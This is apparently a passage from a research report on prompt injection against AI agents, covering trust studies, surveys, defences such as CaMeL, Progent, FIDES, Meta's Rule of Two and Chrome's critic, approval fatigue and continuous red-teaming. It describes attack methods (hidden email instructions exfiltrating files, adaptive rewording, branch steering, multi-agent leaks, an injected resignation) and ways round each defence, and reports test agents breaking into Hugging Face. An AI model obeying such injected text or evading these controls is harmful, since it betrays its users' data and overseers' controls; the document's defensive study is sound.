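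Attackers usually design prompt injections to be invisible to the user, unlike ransom demands. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing between job candidates or handling email, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. With only a standard disclaimer, participants noticed a risk 8.6% of the time and correctly identified the attack 2.7% of the time. Alerts that interrupted the task raised these rates to 25.0% and 17.2%.

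Participants who missed the attack often trusted AI agents more at the end than at the beginning, presumably because the work seemed to have gone well. Of those who noticed it under the two stronger kinds of warning, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future, though they may not have acted on that a month later. Technical experts were often easier to deceive than other people, because they paid more attention to whether the agent was working properly than to what it produced. This matters for organisations, where technical staff often decide which tools everyone else may use.

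In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no significant loss of trust in AI agents after any of six kinds of attack. They asked 39 people how willing they would be to hand web tasks such as booking a flight to an agent, and asked again after each task, which involved pages containing one of the attacks. But the participants did the tasks themselves, so they never saw an agent fail. Most of them probably didn't notice the attacks either, since 38 of the 39 accepted a privacy policy with malicious instructions in it. A study of this size could also miss a change smaller than about half a standard deviation.

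An attack can't reduce someone's trust unless they know about it, so public trust depends less on how many attacks happen than on how many become publicly known.

### How far does trust recover?

Trust can return quickly if the system works well again. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car that swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds, twice in a 15-minute drive. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 at eight points. Trust fell immediately after a failure and then recovered fully. Whether the failures came early or late in the drive made no difference. But the participants risked only a brief unpleasant experience, and people who have lost money or private messages to a thief may take longer to regain trust.

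Apologies also seem to help restore trust, but only partly. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a robot that delivered materials. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery, then fell to 57.0 when the robot failed. After the robot apologised and showed a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, trust fell by 20.1 points and recovered 38% of the loss. Some of this recovery might have happened without the apology, since trust in Ebinger and colleagues' simulated car recovered without one.

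The content of an apology also matters. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), earlier research on robots found that an apology with an explanation is among the most effective ways to repair trust, and that specific explanations work better than generic ones. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users also broadly preferred apologies that explained the mistake, although they disagreed about how a chatbot should apologise for making something up.

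*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as a robot's failures accumulate. Promises are especially risky because trust falls further when a robot breaks one than when it fails after a simpler attempt to repair trust. This matters for developers of AI agents because nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection. A company can stand by a claim that it has fixed a particular vulnerability, but if it promises that its agent is now safe from hidden instructions, it will probably have to apologise again, with less effect.

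*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot gave different explanations for its failures. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside factors and least when it blamed a lack of integrity. A developer whose product has been attacked can truthfully blame the attacker, but that excuse becomes much weaker if customers learn that the developer knew about the flaw, could have added a defence and launched without it. The attack then gives customers reason to doubt the developer's honesty as well as its competence.

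By this reasoning, a premature release should reduce trust more than an equally harmful attack that nobody could have foreseen. This is plausible, but it applies results about robots to companies. Customers may also never learn what a developer knew before launch, or may not care as long as the product is useful.

### Does it help to admit flaws?

Security researchers often argue that a company earns trust by being open about its weaknesses. The experiments give this view some support, but they also show that openness can create false reassurance. In the study by Li and colleagues, the more visible warnings raised trust among many people who then missed the attack. One participant said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". While a compromised agent was deceiving them, the warning had reassured people that somebody was looking after their security.

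The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed notice. Readers checked sources more often with either notice, and most often with the detailed one. The short notice therefore looks like a good compromise for publishers. But when Anthropic published the attack success rates for its browser assistant, it disclosed a weakness that could directly harm users, who could react quite differently from readers told that AI helped to write an article.

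A loss of trust is not always harmful. In Li and colleagues' study, people who noticed an attack had started with lower trust than those who didn't (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). They were also more likely to have had a bad experience with AI before (81% against 65%). An operator should want users to trust its system about as much as the system deserves. Users may well now trust an agent that can send files and make payments more than it deserves.

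### Opinion has soured while use has grown

Surveys cover far more people than these experiments, but they are mostly about AI in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The poll was run by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago.

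Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples and found more people negative than positive in all five. The numbers varied a good deal with the wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. In Quinnipiac's survey, 34% expected more good than harm and 55% expected more harm.

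AI use, by contrast, has grown. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of US adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Those totals are worldwide, so they can't be compared directly with American polls, but Gallup found a similar pattern across countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about AI's future, according to Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026).

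Well-publicised security problems don't seem to have driven people away from OpenClaw either. Scans found more and more installations after the one-click flaw and the malicious add-ons became public. New users could have outnumbered those who left, so the growth shows only that the publicity did not stop the software from spreading.

People can keep using a product they don't trust. They may worry about what AI will do to society but still find it useful for writing letters. NORC found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% over the same months in 2025, and some of those workers probably use AI because their employer expects it. Others may react to a breach by switching to a competitor, which would hurt one company without changing the total number of users. Growing use is therefore weak evidence of trust, though it is good evidence that distrust hasn't yet stopped people from using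 AI.

### Did security failures cause the change in opinion?

If attacks and security failures eroded public trust, opinion of AI should have worsened as they became more common. The longest series of surveys comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked US adults since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
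|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT launched. Agents that could read email and act on web pages reached the public mostly in 2025, and concern has barely changed since. The 2026 survey took place in late June, after the US government's order against Fable 5 but before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

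Other questions did show a change in 2026. According to Semafor, a survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly four in ten US adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The survey took place in early May, before the Fable 5 dispute and the Hugging Face break-in, so neither can explain the increase. The problems with OpenClaw came early enough to have contributed, although most Americans have probably never heard of it.

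Comparing polls from before and after the summer gives no clear answer. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The pollsters recruit people differently and worded the question differently, so the lower figure is not evidence that worry decreased, but it does make a large increase over the summer less likely. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a poll from 18 to 21 September. Even a clear change between two dates would not identify its cause, because much else happened that summer.

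People mostly name other worries, and jobs come up often. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs, as did nearly 8 in 10 in the Gallup survey. A Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found that higher electricity costs worried more people than job losses did, by 29% to 21%. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports on an October Pew survey of 5,273 adults. A larger share than before thought AI was moving too fast, and young adults accounted for a rise in concern about the environment and education.

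Party differences also suggest that attacks are not the main cause. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Supporters of both parties use the same chatbots and face the same attackers, so the 22-point gap probably reflects politics and values more than experience of security failures. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research in several countries, adds slower-moving causes, including systems whose workings people can't understand, low trust in governments and companies, and exaggerated portrayals in popular media. False answers from chatbots probably contribute too, since nearly a third of participants in the hallucination study reported a significant loss of trust.

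Pew Research Center (2026) found that majorities of Americans expect AI to put their personal information at risk. Respondents may have been thinking of hackers, but they may equally have been thinking of the AI companies that collect the information. Asking about the two separately would show how much each worries people, but not whether a particular attack caused the worry.

### How to measure the cost of a premature release

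No published study appears to isolate the effect of premature release on trust. Surveys can't separate it from other causes, and the experiments compare failure with success rather than a foreseen failure with an unforeseen one.

In a suitable experiment, researchers would give several thousand people the same assistant for a few weeks, using invented personal data to prevent harm. They would then randomly divide the participants into three groups. The first would read that attackers had got into the system through a flaw that the developer knew about before launch and could have fixed. The second would read about the same attack, with the same damage, through a flaw nobody had suspected. The third would read nothing about an attack. The difference in trust between the second and third groups would measure the effect of the attack, and the difference between the first and second would measure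 the additional effect of releasing too early.

The researchers should record what people do as well as what they say. They could count how many people still use the assistant after a day, a month and three months, and how many withdraw its permission to read their email. A separate group of managers who approve software could read the same three accounts and decide whether to allow the assistant at work. Together, these measures would cover all three kinds of trust.

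The study would have to be much larger than the simulator experiments. Suppose 60% of people would keep using the assistant after an unforeseen attack and 55% after a foreseen one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group. For a company with a billion users, a loss of 5 percentage points would mean 50 million people.

A developer could collect more realistic evidence during a staged release by inviting people from its waiting list in random order. If a flaw became public halfway through, the developer could compare how the news affected willingness to use the product among people who already had it and people who were still waiting. Random order is essential because people who rush to try a new product are usually more forgiving of its faults than those who come later.

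## Which design choices limit what an attack can do?

Training and filters make it less likely that hidden instructions will hijack an AI system, but a persistent attacker can often get past them. Other designs limit what a hijacked system can do, however many times the attacker tries. One of the strictest, CaMeL, stopped every attack of the kind it targets on the AgentDojo benchmark, though the agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% without CaMeL. Such designs work much less well when what the agent should do depends on something it has to read first.

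In the attack on the email assistant, the wrapper passes a message with hidden text to the model (step 3), and the model issues a request to open a private file (step 4) and then another to send the file's contents to the attacker (step 5). The table shows where each measure would stop this attack and how an attacker might bypass it.

| Measure | Where the attack stops | How an attacker might still succeed |
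|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Step 4: the model ignores the hidden text | Reword the text until the model obeys |
| Classifier on incoming mail | Step 3: the model never receives the message | Make the text read like routine office business |
| Marking the email as data | Step 4: the model only summarises the text | Present the theft as part of the summary |
| Planning before reading | Step 4: the plan has no step that opens the file | Distort the summary itself |
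| Limiting permissions | Step 5: the assistant may write only to known contacts | Misuse a permission that remains |
| Isolation | Step 4 or 5: the file is out of reach, or nothing can leave | Find a connection that the operator overlooked |
| Asking the user | Step 5: the user refuses to send the message | Hope that the user clicks "approve" |

### Lowering the chance of a hijack

An operator can add training, classifiers and markers without removing any of the agent's tools. A well-trained model may need little other defence against standard attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) tested five models, each on 949 cases with planted instructions. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed for GPT-5.5 might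 still succeed.

Repeated attempts can make a prompt injection attack much more likely to succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Later Claude models resist injection far better but still don't guarantee protection.

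Marking text as data takes fewer resources than training but gives weaker protection. When Bayoumi and colleagues tested marking alone against jailbreaks on Qwen, it cut the success rate of a single fixed prompt from 34.0% to 20.3%. With ten tries, the attacker succeeded on 56.7% of requests, compared with 74.3% without the markers. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.6% to 12.4%.

Most of the layered defence's advantage over markers alone came from its check on the model's answer. The check reads the answer in a fresh context without the attacker's prompt, so the attacker has less opportunity to influence it. But the check also accounts for some of the extra refusals of harmless requests. Operators of classifiers also have to choose between stopping more attacks and refusing fewer harmless requests, as Anthropic did when it set a wide safety margin for Fable 5.

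These measures become less effective as attackers put in more work, but a fixed limit on the agent's actions doesn't. An assistant that can write only to its user's contacts can't send a file to a stranger, however cleverly the instructions hidden in an email are worded. Those instructions could still make the assistant give its user a false summary, so operators still have reason to make hijacking less likely.

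### Limiting permissions

The simplest limit is to leave out tools the job does not need. An assistant that summarises email doesn't have to open files. Operators often give an agent the same login as its user, which lets it do everything the user can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorised to take.

A finer-grained method checks every action against rules that depend on the task. In Progent, an ordinary program sits between the model and its tools and blocks any tool call that isn't on a list of permitted calls. A language model writes the list from the user's request and can extend it as the work goes on. An attacker who deceives the agent with an injection can therefore do harm only through a permitted call.

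Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on part of AgentDojo, using the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules. They also devised an adaptive attack on the rule-writing model. The attack described the malicious action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised, to try to get the model to add it to the list of allowed actions.

| Application | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
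|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The task-completion figures come from runs with the standard attack. In banking, Progent blocked nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, without reducing the number of completed tasks. In the workspace tests, it halved the number of completed tasks and prevented no attacks, because the small model didn't follow the injected instructions even without Progent. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

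The adaptive attack may have failed because it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its softer wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why it did worse than the standard attack. They work for a company that builds products on this kind of defence, but they acknowledge that a test of one handwritten attack on one small model is limited evidence.

### CaMeL: plan first, read afterwards

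Fixing the structure of a command before adding any outside text defeated SQL injection, and CaMeL applies a similar idea to agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, building on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain how it works with an example in *CaMeLoT*. A user wants to send Bob a message about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel.

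1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no outside content. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and stores them under a name such as "messages". The planning model never sees what they contain.
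3. The interpreter gives the messages to a reading model and asks for Bob's address. This model has no tools. Hidden instructions may make it return a wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their restrictions, so the extracted address still counts as untrusted.
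5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's rules. A rule might forbid sending a message to an address that came from an untrusted source, or require the user's approval.

Willison's original proposal did not include the labels, so anyone in the channel could post "Bob's new address is..." and receive the message meant for Bob, even if the agent followed its plan exactly. Separating the two models protects the choice of actions, while the labels and rules protect the data those actions use.

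In the email example, the user asks for a summary of the new mail. The plan is to fetch the mail, have the reading model summarise it and show the result. The hidden text reaches the reading model, which may follow it and output a request to open the private file. The interpreter treats that output as summary text. No step in the plan opens a file or sends anything, so the attack stops at step 4.

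Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent running on OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. None of the injection attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent processed 2.8 times as much input text and produced 2.7 times as much output, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

### What CaMeL does and does not guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that the agent takes only actions that the planning model wrote down before outside content could influence it. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but can't add new branches. If the operator has written suitable rules, the interpreter also enforces them on each tool call. Unlike a low attack success rate, this guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried.

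CaMeL depends on correct labels and a sound interpreter. Researchers have tested it mostly against fixed sets of attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues caution that earlier defences also looked strong at that stage. An attacker who knows the design would look for a mislabelled source or a missing rule. For instance, if a user pastes an attacker's text into a request, that text gets the same authority as the rest of the request.

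CaMeL also does not prevent the reading model from producing a false summary, and a user who believes the summary may do what the attacker wants. It treats its tools' descriptions as trusted, so it would not stop a malicious add-on like the one that stole WhatsApp histories by rewriting its own description.

Information can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. If a plan fetches a certain web page only when a private file mentions a merger, the page's owner can learn about the merger from the visit, even though the agent sent no data. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two leaks of this general kind, called side channels, against their own system.

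### Tasks that a fixed plan can't do

A plan can allow for some uncertainty. If the user says "add any meeting requests to my calendar", the planning model can write a program that has the reading model check whether each email is a meeting request and, if so, extract the date and time. The planning model can specify what to do with these answers without having them.

A request like "Do whatever my manager's email asks" conflicts with CaMeL's design, because the user wants outside text to control the agent and CaMeL prevents that. The email might ask for a flight booking, a report or a payment, so the planner can't choose the tools without reading it, and reading it would expose the planner to hidden instructions.

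How much this matters depends on the agent's tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested ten defences on tasks that change as the agent proceeds, such as those that turn out to require a one-time code from an email. According to *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, CaMeL completed none of the tasks on that benchmark. All the defences did poorly there, and *AgentDyn* notes that agents often lost marks because they stopped to ask the user for confirmation. The tasks were deliberately open-ended, so CaMeL's zero doesn't invalidate its 77% on AgentDojo, but operators should check which benchmark is closer to their customers' requests.

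Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is more flexible. It also hides untrusted text from the planner, but the planner works one step at a time and can choose to read the text. After that, the system treats everything the planner decides as untrusted and blocks risky actions unless the user approves them. An agent could therefore read the manager's email and draft a reply by itself, but would need the user's approval to send it.

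On AgentDojo, these strict designs complete up to 30% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is unfair, because few companies would let an unprotected agent send messages or make payments without approval. The Microsoft-led team therefore measured how many tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's small o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way. FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version that knows the security rules and takes them into account when planning, finished 59.1%.

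For some jobs, isolation doesn't reduce how many tasks an agent completes. The same team tested Prudentia on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where the agent had to post a comment or upvote a post. Planted instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the site and model, and never diverted Prudentia. With every model, Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because the planted instructions didn't distract it. But these tasks suited the design unusually well, since an agent doesn't need to read a post to upvote it.

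### Agents that use screens or other agents

CaMeL began with tools that have clear meanings, such as "send email". An agent that operates a computer instead clicks on points on a screen, and the same click might open a menu or delete a file. The agent normally looks at the screen after each click to decide what to do next, but a planner that can't see the screen can't work this way.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, worked around this by having the planner write fallback steps for whatever it might meet, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average plan was 213 lines of code, compared with 52 on AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without isolation, the isolated version succeeded on 31 (28%) at the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts, though the second figure assumes somebody can recognise the successful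 attempt. The drop in success rate is much larger than on AgentDojo.

The long plans also gave attackers more branches to exploit. In one demonstration, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on a site the attacker had chosen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Checks by other models stopped some versions of the attack and missed others. Even so, the attacker could choose only among actions already in the plan, which is a great improvement over an agent that will follow any instruction.

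Connecting several protected agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to a recipient. Each agent ran CaMeL. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator handled the summary as untrusted data but included it in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner took the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent emailed the data to the attacker.

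Their solution is to pass instructions and data between agents separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. In the 949 test cases, the average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, also worked on this study, so independent confirmation would be useful.

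On a second benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and adding the separate channels lowered their completion rate by less than one further point. Strict designs therefore reduce task completion less when the model is a better planner. The security benefit is also harder to measure in better planners, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test without CaMeL. Whether a 13-point loss is acceptable depends on how much harm one new attack could do.

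Two other successors deal with time. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole job, such as "close every incident ticket before finishing". CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks all possible paths through a plan before running it. It shows any path that breaks a rule to the planner, which can try again. It sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops. *SPA* (2026) extends the labels to agents that keep data between requests, so text an attacker planted on Monday is still labeled untrusted when the agent uses it on Friday.

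### Meta's Rule of Two

Most operators will not rebuild their agents around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule they can apply on paper. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
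- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The attack works because the email assistant has all three. Meta suggests removing any one of them. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the hidden text can't reach the model unless the attacker has taken over a trusted sender's account. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no private file to open. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients or must show each draft to the user, so the attack stops at step 5.

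An agent's permissions can also change partway through a job. It might search the web first, with no access to private data, and then lose its outside connections before it opens the company's files. Any hidden instructions it picked up on the web could still influence its work, but it could no longer send the files out.

Meta's announcement gives no attack success rates, and nobody appears to have tested the rule independently. The reasoning behind the rule is sound for data theft, which requires both access to the data and a way to send it out, but is less complete for other harms. An agent with no private data can still send spam, and one with no outside connection can still mislead its user. Meta acknowledges both limits and says the rule will be hard to apply to some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

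### Chrome and ChatGPT

A browser agent tends to have all three of Meta's properties, since it reads any page, uses the accounts its user has logged in to, and can fill in forms. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google tries to limit the resulting risk. One safeguard is a second model called the User Alignment Critic, which Google Cloud says drew partly on CaMeL. The critic receives the user's goal and a description of the agent's next action, but not the web page. If an agent that should be summarising mail tries to open a private file, the critic can block the action.

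The critic is much easier to add than CaMeL because the main model can still read pages and change its plans. But the critic is also a model making a judgement, so it offers no guarantee. An attacker would try to choose an action that looks relevant to the user's goal.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. In the full design, the agent may read some sites and may click or type on a smaller set. If a user wants to buy ingredients for a recipe, the agent might be allowed to read a cooking site and to read and act on a supermarket's site, but have no access to the user's webmail. An injection on the cooking site then can't reach the mail. Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent can both read and act, to see how the restrictions affected real tasks.

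Another classifier checks each page for injections, and Chrome asks the user to confirm certain actions. For banking and medical sites, Chrome uses a fixed list to decide when to ask. For purchases and messages, Parker says the agent "will try to pause", which is a weaker guarantee than a fixed list.

Google has published no attack success rates for the combined system, but a University of Washington paper, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, provides some outside evidence. The researchers hijacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and used it to steal data from one website through another. They found that the conditions for the same attack also existed in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, if an injection succeeded. They demonstrated the complete theft only on Atlas, so the study shows that browsers need such limits but doesn't measure how well Google's work.

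OpenAI chose a blunter approach for people with sensitive data. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for business customers in February, and the company extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode turns off agent mode, deep research, file downloads and live connections to other services. ChatGPT can still browse, but only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so a hijacked model can't leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it visits.

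Hidden instructions can still enter through a stored page or an uploaded file and distort the answer. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that Lockdown Mode aims to stop the "final stage" of data theft, and thinks the mode looks very good. This is an expert's opinion of the design, not a test result. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that, according to OpenAI, data could still escape through apps that remain switched on or through undiscovered techniques.

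The setting removes most of what makes ChatGPT useful as an agent. OpenAI says most people don't need it, which is reasonable for someone who asks for recipes. A lawyer might turn it on for one confidential case and off again afterwards.

### When the user has to decide

FIDES, the Rule of Two and Chrome all rely on the user's approval when the agent needs to do something risky. Kolluri and colleagues counted no successful attacks on AgentDojo partly because they assumed that a person would refuse any malicious action. Anthropic's experience with its programming agent, Claude Code, suggests that this assumption is far too optimistic.

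Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested whether people noticed dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier stopped 937 (89%). The share that people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

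This decline is called approval fatigue. Someone who has clicked "approve" 50 times without trouble has little reason to read the next request closely, especially when busy, and may approve an attacker's command. A long command may be hard to understand even if they read it.

In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most subscribers. Anthropic both ran the test and sells the product. The test used a fixed set of commands rather than an attacker who had studied the classifier, so the 89% could fall a long way under an adaptive attack. Even so, people did so badly that having them approve every command isn't a strong defence. Isolation doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new ability.

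People may oversee agents better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many rejections probably had nothing to do with security, but they suggest that users read the plans.

Prudentia lets the user approve a piece of data instead of each action that follows from it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can read it once and declare it trustworthy, which replaces ten separate approvals. With the o4-mini model, this and better planning cut the number of approvals by almost half compared with FIDES, while the share of completed tasks fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. But if the user misses a hidden instruction in the email, that one approval also authorises any action the instruction calls for.

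For the email assistant, the best compromise is probably to ask the user for approval only when a message would go to an unfamiliar address. A user who sends 40 messages a day might see two questions instead of 40. The wrapper should check each address against the user's contacts and trigger the question, because a hijacked model can't be trusted to ask. It should also show the real address and the name of any private file in the message, rather than the model's description of them. If the assistant works overnight, the wrapper can hold messages that need approval until the user wakes up.

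## What shortens exposure after launch?

Isolation and narrow permissions limit the harm an attack can do, but attackers will still find weaknesses in a released system. A weakness stays useful to them until defenders discover it, the developer repairs it and the repair reaches users. A company that hosts its own model can get a repair to users almost immediately. Repair is also getting faster, and one security company now retrains its classifier against a new threat in 16–24 hours. Discovery is often the slowest stage, and developers publish few figures about it.

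### Discovery, repair and adoption

Suppose an AI assistant with a million users has a serious flaw that attackers know about from the first day. The developer needs 20 days to discover it and 2 days to write and test a repair. If the developer hosts the assistant, everyone gets the repair within minutes. If the assistant runs on users' own computers, each user has to install an update. Say that 10% never do, and that each week half of the others who haven't yet updated do so. The users who eventually update then wait an average of 7/ln 2, or about 10 days.

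| Stage | Hosted by the developer | Installed by users |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery (20 days) | 20 million user-days | 20 million |
| Repair (2 days) | 2 million | 2 million |
| Adoption (first year) | almost none | 46 million |
| Total | 22 million | 68 million |

For the hosted assistant, finding the flaw in half the time would remove 45% of the exposure, while halving the repair time would remove less than 5%. For the installed assistant, the 100,000 people who never update account for more than half of its total exposure. These numbers are invented, but slow updating is a real problem, as the many outdated OpenClaw installations showed.

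Some days of exposure are also more dangerous than others, because attackers can learn from a published repair before users install it. If the repair is incomplete, as Perplexity's first attempt to fix Comet was, the flaw stays open while the developer tries again.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

A test before launch covers one version of a system and the attacks its testers can think of. In continuous red-teaming, the developer keeps attacking its own product as the product and the known attacks change. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company automated this for its browser agent.

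OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent with prompt injections. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection several times before settling on a final version. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

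In one attack it found, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says its attacker also found strategies that neither its human red-teamers nor outside reports had identified. This work led to the December update to Atlas. OpenAI published no success rates or response times, so its account shows that the method finds real flaws but not how many it misses.

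Bug bounties bring in people who think differently from the developer's own testers. The developer pays outsiders to report a flaw privately, which gives them a reason not to sell or publish it. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks, though its announcement named no payouts. In an earlier public contest that Anthropic ran in February 2025, 339 people spent a week trying to get past an experimental set of classifiers. Four beat all eight levels, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. That is little money for several serious weaknesses, but a criminal buyer may offer more for a jailbreak that unlocks something valuable.

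Operators also need to watch the live system, because some attackers will find flaws that no tester reported. When Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly, according to Fortune (2025). But a developer's own monitoring can be unreliable. Hugging Face detected a break-in and shut the intruders out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, KQED reports.

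Once monitoring identifies a malicious user, the operator can close the account. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, but by then the group had broken into a few of its targets. Banned attackers can also return with a new account or a stolen key, and banning a stolen key's account may lock out its rightful owner. Bans don't stop prompt injection, because the person who wrote the hidden instructions may not have an account. The operator has to block the text or the page that carries it.

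### Retraining in hours

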